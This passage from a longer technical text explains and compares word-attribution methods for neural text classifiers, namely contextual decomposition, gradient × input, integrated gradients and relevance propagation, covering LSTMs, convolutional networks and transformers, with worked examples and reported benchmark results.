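Suppose the terms are 2 and 1, so the total to divide is tanh(3) ≈ 0.995. If the 2 comes first, it gets tanh(2) ≈ 0.964. If it comes second, it gets tanh(3) − tanh(1) ≈ 0.233. Its share is the average, 0.599, and the same calculation gives the 1 a share of 0.396. The larger term is twice the smaller one but gets only about 1.5 times the credit, because tanh flattens as its input grows.

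This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Each player receives the average amount they add when they join, taken over all possible joining orders. Contextual decomposition applies the rule inside each activation function, where there are never more than four terms. Its final scores only approximate the Shapley values of the words; computing those exactly would require running the LSTM on every combination of words. Murdoch and colleagues departed from the rule by always placing the bias first, which gave better results.

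Once every gate is a sum of shares, multiplying two of them gives a sum of products. Let $\mathbf{i}^\beta_t$ be the share of the input gate that comes from the phrase, including the current word if it lies in the phrase. Let $\mathbf{i}^b_t$ be the share of the bias, and write the forget gate and the candidate values in the same way. The phrase's part of the new cell state is

$$\boldsymbol{\beta}^c_t = (\mathbf{f}^\beta_t + \mathbf{f}^b_t) \odot \boldsymbol{\beta}^c_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}^\beta_t \odot (\mathbf{g}^\beta_t + \mathbf{g}^b_t) + \mathbf{i}^b_t \odot \mathbf{g}^\beta_t .$$

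The phrase therefore gets the products of its own shares with each other and with the biases. All other products go to $\boldsymbol{\gamma}^c_t$, including the product of two biases and any product that involves a word outside the phrase. The last step divides $\tanh(\mathbf{c}_t)$ between the two parts by the same averaging and multiplies each part by the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues also tried splitting the output gate, but this didn't improve the results.

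Contextual decomposition runs the LSTM separately for each phrase. Scoring every word of a review is therefore about as slow as occlusion, and scoring every sequence of consecutive words in a 160-word review would take 12,880 runs.

### "Fun but" again

In the one-cell example from cell decomposition, the word "fun" adds 0.8 to the memory, while "but" adds nothing and sets the forget gate to 0.1. If the bias alone would have set this gate to 0.9 and the previous hidden state doesn't affect it, then counting the bias first gives the bias a share of 0.9 and "but" a share of −0.8.

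| Chosen phrase | Phrase's part of the final memory | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fun" | 0.72 | −0.64 | 0.631 |
| "but" | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| "fun but" | 0.08 | 0 | 0.080 |

When the phrase is "fun", the method assigns the forgetting caused by "but" to the remainder instead of the phrase. So "fun" keeps a high score even though almost none of its contribution reaches the output. For the same reason, "favorite" can get a positive score in "used to be my favorite".

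The word "but" still scores zero, as it does under cell decomposition, so using contextual decomposition only on single words would miss its effect. The effect appears in the interaction, which is the phrase's score minus the scores of its words (0.080 − 0.631 − 0 = −0.551). Omission gave "but" a similar score, −0.584.

The score for "fun" also depends slightly on "but". If the forget gate had stayed at 0.9, the class score would have been tanh(0.72) ≈ 0.617 instead of 0.631. The scores differ because a term's share of the tanh depends on the other term. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, identify this as a general flaw, since a score meant to come from the phrase alone changes with the surrounding words. Their alternative, sampling and contextual decomposition, uses a language model to generate other words around the phrase and averages each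 activation's share over these contexts.

### Tests on sentiment

Murdoch and colleagues compared their method with four others on LSTMs trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and Yelp reviews. In the first test, they correlated each method's word scores with the weights of a logistic regression, a linear model that ignores word order.

The second test used Treebank reviews in which a phrase making up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. It measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. A value of 1 means complete separation, and 0 means that positive phrases did not tend to score higher.

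| Method | Word correlation, Treebank | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

For single words, contextual decomposition does only slightly better than integrated gradients on the Treebank, and cell decomposition beats it on Yelp. Contextual decomposition has a clearer advantage on phrases. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score, and cell decomposition tended to score negative phrases above positive ones.

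Gradient × input came last on words but second on phrases. One reason for its low rank on words may be that Murdoch and colleagues took the gradient of the probability instead of the class score. With two classes, this multiplies every score in a review by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 when the LSTM is 60% confident but 0.01 when it is 99% confident. The same word can then score very differently in two reviews, which lowers a correlation computed across reviews. They corrected scaling problems in integrated gradients by dividing each review's scores by their standard deviation, and the same correction might have helped gradient × input.

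The standard of comparison is a more basic problem. Arras and colleagues' objection to comparisons with a linear model applies to the word test, and they extend it to the phrase tests because the Treebank's human labels describe each phrase without the rest of its sentence. As with "favorite", a score that looks wrong out of context may still be faithful. Labels that ignore context also favour contextual decomposition, which is designed to ignore it too. The results are good evidence that its phrase scores are plausible, but weak evidence that they are faithful.

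A simpler way to score a phrase by itself is to run the network on the phrase alone. Jin and colleagues tested this baseline by correlating phrase scores with the Treebank's human labels. On their LSTM, the baseline's correlation was 0.559, compared with 0.473 for contextual decomposition and 0.566 for their sampling version. On the transformer BERT, it also beat contextual decomposition, 0.489 to 0.307, but was well below the sampling version's 0.602. Their word-level results also differ from Murdoch and colleagues'. On a Treebank LSTM, contextual decomposition had a correlation of 0.623 with linear weights, slightly below occlusion's 0.649. The ranking therefore depends on details of the model and set-up, even on the same dataset.

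### Detecting negation

The negation test makes better use of the method's ability to score phrases. Murdoch and colleagues searched the Treebank for short phrases that begin with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" or "isn't very interesting". To measure the interaction, they subtracted the scores of the negation and the part it negates from the score of the whole phrase. If the LSTM has learned how negation works, the interaction should be positive for the first example and negative for the second.

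In plots of contextual decomposition's interactions, the two groups are clearly separate and lie near the extremes of the range for short phrases generally. Occlusion can also produce interactions, but its two groups overlapped around zero. The other three methods can't be tested this way because their phrase scores are sums of word scores, so the interaction is always zero. The test uses the human labels only to sort the phrases into two groups, so contextual decomposition could still get the direction of an interaction right and its size wrong.

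The vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}_T$ also contains information that the score omits. Murdoch and colleagues averaged it over all occurrences of a phrase and looked for phrases with similar vectors. The phrases nearest to "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", while "not entertaining" was close to "not funny". These examples suggest that the LSTM represents a negated word similarly to other phrases with the same sentiment.

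### Which interactions belong to the phrase?

The original rule excludes every product that involves a word outside the phrase, so a phrase's score can omit information that the phrase contributes. In "the boys near the car greet", the subject "boys" determines that the verb is plural, but the words in between help determine when a verb is due. If a gate set by "near the car" lets the plural information through, the original rule assigns that information to the remainder rather than to "boys".

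*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) therefore made the choice adjustable. In its generalised contextual decomposition, multiplying out the forget and input gates gives 15 products, and the user decides which ones count towards the phrase. The original rule selects five. Jumelet and colleagues add the products in which a gate set by other words scales the phrase's content, but leave out those in which a gate set by the phrase scales other words' content. They also add the product of two biases when the current word is in the phrase. In the one-cell example, "fun" would now score 0.080, "but" would score zero and the two would not interact. This matches cell decomposition, so the new rule keeps information that later gates let through but no longer shows the effect of "but".

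One study applied the method to an LSTM language model and tested whether the model favoured the correct form of a verb. It then kept only selected parts of the decomposition and checked which form those parts favoured. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form was favoured.

| Subject | Noun before the verb | Full model | Subject's part only | Gate biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
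| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

The biases alone almost always favour a singular verb, so singular is the default that a plural subject has to overcome. Verb frequency doesn't explain this, because the plural forms of the test verbs occurred over five times as often as the singular forms in the training data.

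Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for gender in sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". The biases alone gave "he" a higher score than "she" in every sentence. When both people had jobs stereotypically held by women, the full model still scored "he" higher in 84.6% of cases. This default does match the training data, in which "he" was nearly four times as common as "she".

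A method that divides all the credit among the input words would have to assign this singular default to some of them. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the method treats the biases. Jumelet and colleagues averaged over all orders of the terms rather than placing the bias first, because the share of a bias placed first does not depend on how large the other terms are. They then removed every product involving a bias and tested simple sentences with a singular subject. The subject's part still favoured the correct verb 69.7% of the time with all orders, but only 7.7% with the bias first. Both versions suggest a singular default, but they give very different estimates of how much the subject contributes.

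Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used the interactions to study how an LSTM combines words. For words $A$ and $B$, they divided the length of $\boldsymbol{\beta}_{A \cup B} - (\boldsymbol{\beta}_A + \boldsymbol{\beta}_B)$ by the length of $\boldsymbol{\beta}_{A \cup B}$. In an LSTM language model, this ratio was generally higher for words close together in the sentence's grammatical structure, even among pairs separated by the same number of words. They also found that the two parts of the split together matched the full output to within 0.001% on average, but warned that this doesn't test whether the method divides credit correctly between a phrase and its interactions.

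### Convolutional networks

The method is simpler to extend to a convolutional network, which has no gates. A filter's response is a sum over words, so it splits directly into a phrase part and a remainder. Max pooling selects the same position as in an ordinary forward pass, and the method passes on both parts of the response at that position. Only ReLU needs a rule for dividing its output between the two parts.

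Two groups developed such rules at about the same time. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, average over orders, as in the LSTM version. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, began with a similar rule but found it worked poorly on deep image classifiers. They instead assign $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ to the phrase and the rest of the output to the remainder, and divide each bias between the two parts in proportion to their sizes.

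If a phrase contributes 3 to a filter and the other words contribute −1, the output is 2. Ignoring any bias, averaging gives the phrase 2.5, and Singh and colleagues' rule gives it 3. If the phrase instead contributes −1 and the other words 3, averaging gives the phrase −0.5 and Singh and colleagues' rule gives it 0, so their rule never gives a negative score to a phrase that only lowers the filter's output. When all contributions are positive, as in "poorly designed junk", both rules give the same split as simple arithmetic. Contextual decomposition therefore adds little for a text classifier with one convolutional layer.

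The best rule seems to depend on the network. When Jin and colleagues tested the modified rules from Singh et al. on text, the correlation between phrase scores and the Treebank's phrase labels fell from 0.473 to 0.186 on the LSTM but rose from 0.307 to 0.370 on BERT.

Godin and colleagues studied networks that read a word letter by letter and predict its grammatical features. To check their method, they trained a convolutional network to tell singular from plural Spanish words after adding an artificial character to every singular word but no plural ones. The method gave this character the highest score in every singular test word. When the character was equally common in both classes, the method credited other characters instead. This shows that the method can find a single decisive clue, which is easier than dividing credit among several.

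They also compared a convolutional network with a bidirectional LSTM. Both correctly predicted the past tense for the Finnish verb "olivat" ("were"). The highest-scoring character was "i", the past-tense marker, in the convolutional network and "v" in the LSTM. Although "i" is the linguistically correct answer, the score for "v" may accurately reflect what the LSTM used, since "v" belongs to an ending that often follows the past-tense marker.

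Singh and colleagues also developed an algorithm to choose which phrases to show. It builds a tree of phrases by starting from single words and repeatedly extending phrases by a neighbouring word, giving priority to the extensions that change the score most. For one review that an LSTM misclassified as positive, the tree showed a positive score for "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score for a later, longer phrase, both correct. The error appeared only when the two were joined. In a study with eleven graduate students, the trees helped participants pick the more accurate of two sentiment LSTMs, but the advantage over plain contextual decomposition was not statistically significant.

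### Transformers

A transformer multiplies signals by attention weights, which depend on the text much as an LSTM's gates do. A softmax produces these weights, and Jin and colleagues avoid splitting it. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead calculate separate attention weights from the chosen part alone and assign the difference from the full weights to the remainder. Because the outputs of a softmax always sum to one, the chosen part's weights do too, even when it contributed little to the full weights.

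*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten and Jumelet, 2021) also extended contextual decomposition to attention and used it to study how language models connect subjects to distant verbs. English and Dutch models behaved similarly, but models with attention differed consistently from those without it.

Hsu and colleagues apply the split to the outputs of attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer, instead of to phrases. By measuring how much each head contributes to later ones, they identify the small set of heads responsible for a behaviour, such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to. On three standard tasks, the selected heads closely matched those researchers had found by hand, and the method took seconds where an established automated method often took hours. Keeping only the selected heads could reproduce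 the full model's performance, which tests the decomposition against the network's behaviour instead of human labels.

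## Why do gradient scores work better on convolutional networks than on LSTMs?

Gradient methods need only a network's derivatives, which standard software computes for any neural network, whereas cell decomposition and contextual decomposition need rules written for a particular architecture. But a gradient is the slope of the output at one point, and it explains the size of the output only if the function is close to linear. The function is nearly linear for a text classifier with one convolutional layer, but for an LSTM it curves and can flatten out. Poerner and colleagues found that gradient × input, the best-known gradient score, was generally more successful on convolutional networks than on recurrent ones, and more successful on GRUs than on LSTMs.

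### From a gradient to a word score

The gradient of the class score with respect to a word's embedding, $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} s_k$, has one entry per embedding dimension, so computing the word's relevance score requires reducing the gradient to a single number.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for images. They approximated the class score near a given image by a linear function and ranked the pixels by the size of their coefficients, ignoring the signs. The usual equivalent for text is the gradient norm:

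$$\phi_{\text{norm}}(t,k,X) = \big\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} s_k \big\rVert .$$

A large gradient norm means that a small change to the embedding could change the class score a lot, which is different from the embedding contributing a lot to the score. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But if the person put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and the second for only \$10,000.

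Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions. For a word, the product becomes a dot product:

$$\phi_{\text{g×i}}(t,k,X) = \mathbf{x}_t \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} s_k .$$

The text version comes from Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They represent a word as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's own entry and 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies this list by a matrix to get the word's embedding, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to the 1 equals this dot product. Their score differs from the later one in that they took the absolute value and used the gradient of a training loss with the predicted label reversed, instead of the gradient of the class score.

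Denil and colleagues tested the idea on whole sentences. They ranked the sentences of film reviews by relevance, kept the top fifth and gave them to a separate naive Bayes classifier. It reached 82.84% accuracy, against 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on randomly chosen sentences, so the scores do find sentences typical of a class. But the test has the same weakness as Murdoch and Szlam's rule extraction, because a second classifier's accuracy can't show which sentences the first network used. Their network also used tanh units, not ReLU, so tanh alone does not make gradient scores useless.

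Unlike gradient × input, the gradient norm has no sign. If the output is the probability of one of two classes, every word gets the same score for "positive" as for "negative", because the two probabilities sum to one and their gradients are therefore exact opposites. Poerner and colleagues assume that the missing sign is why the norm did badly in their tests. This is plausible, but the norm also leaves out the embedding, as in the investment example, so their comparison with gradient × input doesn't separate the two effects.

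### Class score or probability?

Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\nabla p_k = p_k \Big( \nabla s_k - \sum_{k'} p_{k'} \nabla s_{k'} \Big).$$

When the output is the probability of class $k$, gradient × input is therefore positive for a word if the word's relevance to the score for class $k$ exceeds its average relevance to the scores for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. If a word has a relevance of 2 to every class score, its relevance to the probability is zero. A word that only lowers another class's score still counts in favour of class $k$, as it does when occlusion uses the probability. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the probability for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

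For explaining a decision, it is less obvious whether to use the gradient of the class score or of the probability. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A two-class network can therefore respond to praise by raising the "positive" score or by lowering the "negative" one, with the same effect on its predictions. If it lowers the "negative" score, the gradient of the "positive" score misses the praise. Poerner and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results, where gradients of the class score did about as well as gradients of the probability or better, except on Yelp reviews, which had only two classes.

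Shrikumar and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the average weights over all classes from each class's weights. With two classes, the adjusted class score is half the difference between the original two scores. Gradient × input ranks the words of a review in the same order whether it is applied to this adjusted score or to the probability, but the adjusted score avoids the factor $p(1-p)$, which shrinks the word scores when the network is confident.

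### What saturation does to the scores

Suppose a unit adds up two inputs, 2 and 1, and applies an activation function to the total.

| | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 0.995 |
| Slope at the total of 3 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Gradient × input | 2 and 1 | 0.020 and 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 and 1 | 0.663 and 0.332 |

The gradient scores add up to the output with ReLU. With tanh, they add up to 0.030, about 3% of the output, because the tanh curve is almost flat at 3. Changing either input slightly therefore has little effect on the output, even though the two inputs together produced all of it.

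The ratio between the scores is still two to one, so saturation in a single unit doesn't change the ranking of its inputs. But it can distort the ranking when a network adds the outputs of several units. Suppose another word feeds 0.1 into a second tanh unit. That unit outputs only 0.0997, but its slope is close to 1, so the word scores 0.099. That is about five times the score of the word that supplied the 2, even though that word contributed far more.

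Integrated gradients replace the slope at the end point with the average slope on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input $X'$, move in a straight line from it to the real text, and average the gradients along the line:

$$\phi_{\text{IG}}(t,k,X) = (\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} s_k\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

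In the example, the average slope of tanh between 0 and 3 is 0.995/3, or 0.332, so integrated gradients gives the two inputs scores of 0.663 and 0.332. Contextual decomposition divides the same total into 0.599 and 0.396 because it averages over the order of the inputs instead of moving them together. Integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline, a property called completeness.

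For text, the baseline is usually a row of all-zero embeddings, which doesn't resemble any real text. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is the limit of an unimportant word. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up as they should.

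Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms because they found no experiment that could distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. One axiom requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same scores, even if they work differently inside. Integrated gradients satisfy this axiom, but cell decomposition is not guaranteed to, because it uses the network's internal states. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms now single out integrated gradients, but that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Other reasonable choices can give different scores. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients from zero give all the credit to the 1. Changing the inputs from zero one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input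 half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective.

### A convolutional network is linear in pieces

The class score of a network with one convolutional layer is a linear function of the embeddings as long as max pooling selects the same n-grams. Its gradient at word $t$ is the sum of the filter slices aligned with that word, each multiplied by its filter's class weight. Gradient × input therefore gives each word in a phrase such as "poorly designed junk" its part of the filter response, multiplied by the filter's class weight.

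Only the constants go uncredited. If $a_j$ is the constant inside filter $j$, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_{t} \phi_{\text{g×i}}(t,k,X) = s_k - b_k - \sum_{j:\,h_j>0} w_{kj}\, a_j .$$

Shrikumar and colleagues also show that on networks like this, layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient × input if its calculation includes the constants.

Integrated gradients improve little on plain gradients for convolutional networks. Halving every embedding halves the words' part of every filter response, and the filter's constant is the same for every n-gram, so max pooling selects the same n-gram at every point on the line from zero to the real text. The two methods can differ only if a constant makes ReLU switch on or off along that line. This fits Poerner and colleagues' results, in which the two methods nearly tied on convolutional networks when they explained the class score.

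These scores can be exact even when they look odd. Jacovi and colleagues describe a filter for positive Yelp reviews that responds strongly to "go wrong", with scores of 3.97 for "go" and 4.12 for "wrong". Reviewers mostly write "can't go wrong", so the network has learned to treat the two words as praise. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a convolutional network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The method correctly linked "how many" to numeric answers, but it also linked "charles" to yes-or-no answers. Like "Kolstad" in the newsgroup posts, "charles" is an implausible clue that the network may really have used.

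Max pooling can also produce misleading scores. In a small model of electronics reviews, it kept a negative-review filter's response of about 2.1 to "good protection" because nothing else in the review scored higher on that filter. Gradient × input counts this response because it enters the class score. Jacovi and colleagues exclude such weak responses, which the classifier can do without, from their explanations.

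A more serious gap is that a filter passes no gradient to the n-grams that max-pooling discards, even when a word in them lowered the filter's output. Another filter in Jacovi and colleagues' work gives "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42 but "is not good" only 1.70, because "not" contributes −3.40 in the middle position. If the highest-scoring trigram in the review scores 3.00, "is not good" gets no gradient from this filter. But zeroing the embedding of "not" would raise the trigram's score to 5.10 and make it the new maximum, so occlusion detects an effect that the gradient misses. Jacovi and colleagues therefore suggest marking such suppressed n-grams in the explanation.

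ReLU also has a flat part. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. This matters most in deeper networks, which can combine units in this way. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network, with two more layers after the pooling, to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two short patterns. In their example sequence, gradient × input missed one of the patterns, and their own method, DeepLIFT, found both. A layer that responds only when both patterns are present can behave like the smaller of two inputs, where the larger one has no gradient. Exact scores therefore depend on the shallow design of the standard text classifier, not just on its use of convolution.

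### Gates and products in an LSTM

An LSTM has several curved functions between a word and the class score. Consider first the additive path. The gradient of the class score with respect to what word $t$ adds to the memory is, along this path alone,

$$\mathbf{w}_k \odot \mathbf{o}_T \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(\mathbf{c}_T)\big) \odot \boldsymbol{\kappa}_t ,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t$ is the fraction of the memory that later forget gates keep. Cell decomposition uses the same fraction. The difference is that the gradient multiplies by the slope of the final tanh, where cell decomposition uses the actual rise of the curve.

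Each word can add almost 1 to an LSTM's memory cell. If the forget gates stay open, three such words bring the cell close to 3, where the slope of tanh is only 0.0099. All the words that contributed to this cell then lose nearly all of their gradient score, while a word that added a little to a cell near 0 keeps its score.

The gates also saturate, a problem Shrikumar and colleagues warn about. Suppose a gate multiplies a signal of 4, and a single word supplies the gate's whole input of 5. The gate's value is 0.993 and its slope is 0.0066, so gradient × input gives the word a score of only 0.13 for its effect on the gate. Without the word, the gate's value would fall to 0.5 and its output would fall from 3.97 to 2, a drop of 1.97, or about fifteen times the word's score.

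Saturation makes gradient scores too small, but multiplication can make them too large. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4 and we treat both as inputs, gradient × input gives each of them the full product of 2, so the scores add up to 4. Integrated gradients from zero gives each of them 1, so the scores add up to 2. An LSTM has both problems, so no simple correction works for every word.

Still, gradients have one advantage over cell decomposition, which is that they also follow the multiplicative path. In the one-cell "fun but" example, "fun" adds 0.8 to the memory and "but" lowers the forget gate from 0.9 to 0.1. We assume the amount "fun" adds is proportional to its embedding.

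| Method | "fun" | "but" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | −0.31 | −0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

The class score is 0.08. Both gradient methods show that "but" counted against the class, which cell decomposition cannot do. Only integrated gradients also show that "fun" strongly supported the class before the network read "but". Integrated gradients therefore explain this sentence best, so the mere presence of gates can't be why gradient methods are weak on LSTMs. The weakness depends on how far the gates and cells of a trained network saturate, and over how many words.

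### Gradients that fade with distance

The gradient for an early word has to pass back through every later step. Along the multiplicative path, each step multiplies the gradient by weight matrices and by the slopes of the gates, and the result often shrinks towards zero. This is the vanishing gradient problem, a well-known obstacle to training recurrent networks. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue that it also makes gradient-based explanations miss early inputs.

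The derivation overstates how much the gradient shrinks as it passes back through an LSTM. It approximates the fraction that survives each backward step as $\mathbf{o}_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(\mathbf{c}_t)) \odot \mathbf{f}_t$ and multiplies these factors together. But on the direct route from cell to cell, only the forget gate repeats; the output gate and the tanh slope enter once, at the end. With all gates fully open and the cell state at 1, the formula leaves 0.02% of the gradient after ten steps, while the direct route leaves 42% after any number of steps.

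A faded score can also be faithful, since a word the LSTM has forgotten should score near zero. A test therefore needs inputs that the network demonstrably used, which Ismail and colleagues' experiments provide. They made artificial sequences of 100 steps, each step containing 100 numbers of random noise. In one block of each sequence, they added 1 to certain numbers for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only that block distinguished the classes. They then measured the overlap between the size of the gradients and the important inputs, with 1 being a perfect match. Their modified LSTM uses input-cell attention to receive a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at every step, so the gradient has a short route back to each input.

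| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Modified LSTM accuracy | Modified LSTM overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (steps 0–30) | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle (steps 30–70) | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Late (steps 70–100) | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The early block is not a useful test of gradients, because the ordinary LSTM was close to guessing. It had hardly learned to use the block, so even an accurate explanation would have shown little there. The middle block is better evidence, since the LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, which it could only do by using the block, and the gradient scores still failed to highlight the block.

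However, the gradient fading over distance can't be the whole reason. Ismail and colleagues also tried an LSTM that takes the maximum over the hidden states of all steps, which gives the gradient a short path to every part of the sequence. It solved all three tasks almost perfectly, but its overlap was at most 0.002, even for the late block.

Their brain-scan experiment is more convincing. The networks had to identify which task a person was doing from recordings that ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the inputs that the ordinary LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from that period. Removing those inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the top tenth ranked by the modified network's gradients lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. So the ordinary LSTM relied on inputs that its own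 gradients had ranked too low.

These results concern the absolute size of gradients on long numerical sequences, and they may not carry over fully to gradient × input on text. Poerner and colleagues' topic and review classifiers also read the text in both directions, so every word was within half the text's length of the end of one reading. Gradients should therefore fade less in those classifiers, and fade most for words in the middle of the text. Input-cell attention, the proposed remedy, replaces the classifier with a new one, so it can't help explain an existing LSTM.

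### Is saturation to blame?

Poerner and colleagues suggest that saturation may explain why gradient × input did worse on recurrent networks than on convolutional ones. They did not measure saturation in their networks, but they did test integrated gradients, which should correct much of the problem if saturation is the main cause. On documents they assembled from sentences of different newsgroup posts, integration barely improved the results for the LSTM, and both kinds of gradient score did much worse than cell decomposition.

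This is evidence against saturation as the main cause, but it isn't decisive. Poerner and colleagues approximated the integral with 50 steps and suggest that smaller steps may be necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for an LSTM translation system, which they describe as highly nonlinear. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the class score would show whether 50 steps were enough. Even an exact integral might not settle the question, because the path runs through scaled-down embeddings unlike anything the LSTM was trained on, and its gates may behave differently there.

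Evidence from other networks also suggests that curved activation functions are not enough to cause the problem. On a simple digit classifier with tanh units, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient × input matched occlusion more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. They infer that the slope at the input was close to the average slope, so the tanh units can't have been badly saturated for those inputs.

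Poerner and colleagues explain the better results on GRUs in the same way. An LSTM's memory cells can grow large, but a GRU's state is always a weighted average of its previous state and new values between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range, where the slope of tanh never falls below 0.42. However, a GRU applies tanh to a weighted sum of the current word and the gated state, not to the state itself, and that sum can be large enough to saturate the tanh. Its two gates can also saturate, as an LSTM's can. A GRU does avoid the LSTM's final tanh over an accumulated memory, which may be the more important difference.

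If GRUs suffer less from saturation, integration should help them less than it helps LSTMs. When Poerner and colleagues used the class score as output, integration helped the LSTM on Yelp reviews and made the GRU's scores worse, which fits this prediction. But the GRU gained more than the LSTM on newsgroup posts and in a task where the networks predicted whether a verb would be singular or plural.

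## How does relevance propagation handle gates?

On an LSTM, gradient × input passes back almost none of a saturated unit's output and counts the product of a gate and a signal twice. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT also work backwards from the class score to the words in a single pass, but they divide up the outputs that the network computed instead of multiplying local gradients. This removes much of the saturation problem. Both methods still need a separate rule for products, and most of the disagreement about using them on LSTMs concerns that rule.

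### Sharing out the class score

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for networks without recurrence, such as convolutional ones. Suppose neuron $j$ adds up its inputs and applies an activation function $f$:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j , \qquad a_j = f(z_j).$$

If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the epsilon rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed to the sum:

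$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero; Poerner and colleagues set it to 0.001. The chosen class's output neuron starts with relevance $s_k$, and every other output neuron starts with zero. The rule then propagates relevance layer by layer down to the embeddings, leaving it unchanged at activation functions. A word's score is the sum of the relevance of its embedding's entries.

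The rule is meant to conserve relevance as it passes from layer to layer, so the word scores should add up to the class score. In practice, $\epsilon$ and the biases absorb some of it. For example, if two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a ReLU neuron with a bias of 1, the output is 4. If the neuron's relevance is also 4, the inputs receive 2 and 1, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1.

One can also divide the bias's share equally among the inputs, which would give them 2.5 and 1.5. The total is then exact, but an input with a weight of zero would also get a share. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that LRP has this weakness in general, because some of its rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. As with cell decomposition, a correct total is no evidence that the credit went to the right words.

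### When LRP is just gradient × input

Write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a coefficient, $R_j = a_j m_j$. Putting this into the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\, m_j , \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\, m_j .$$

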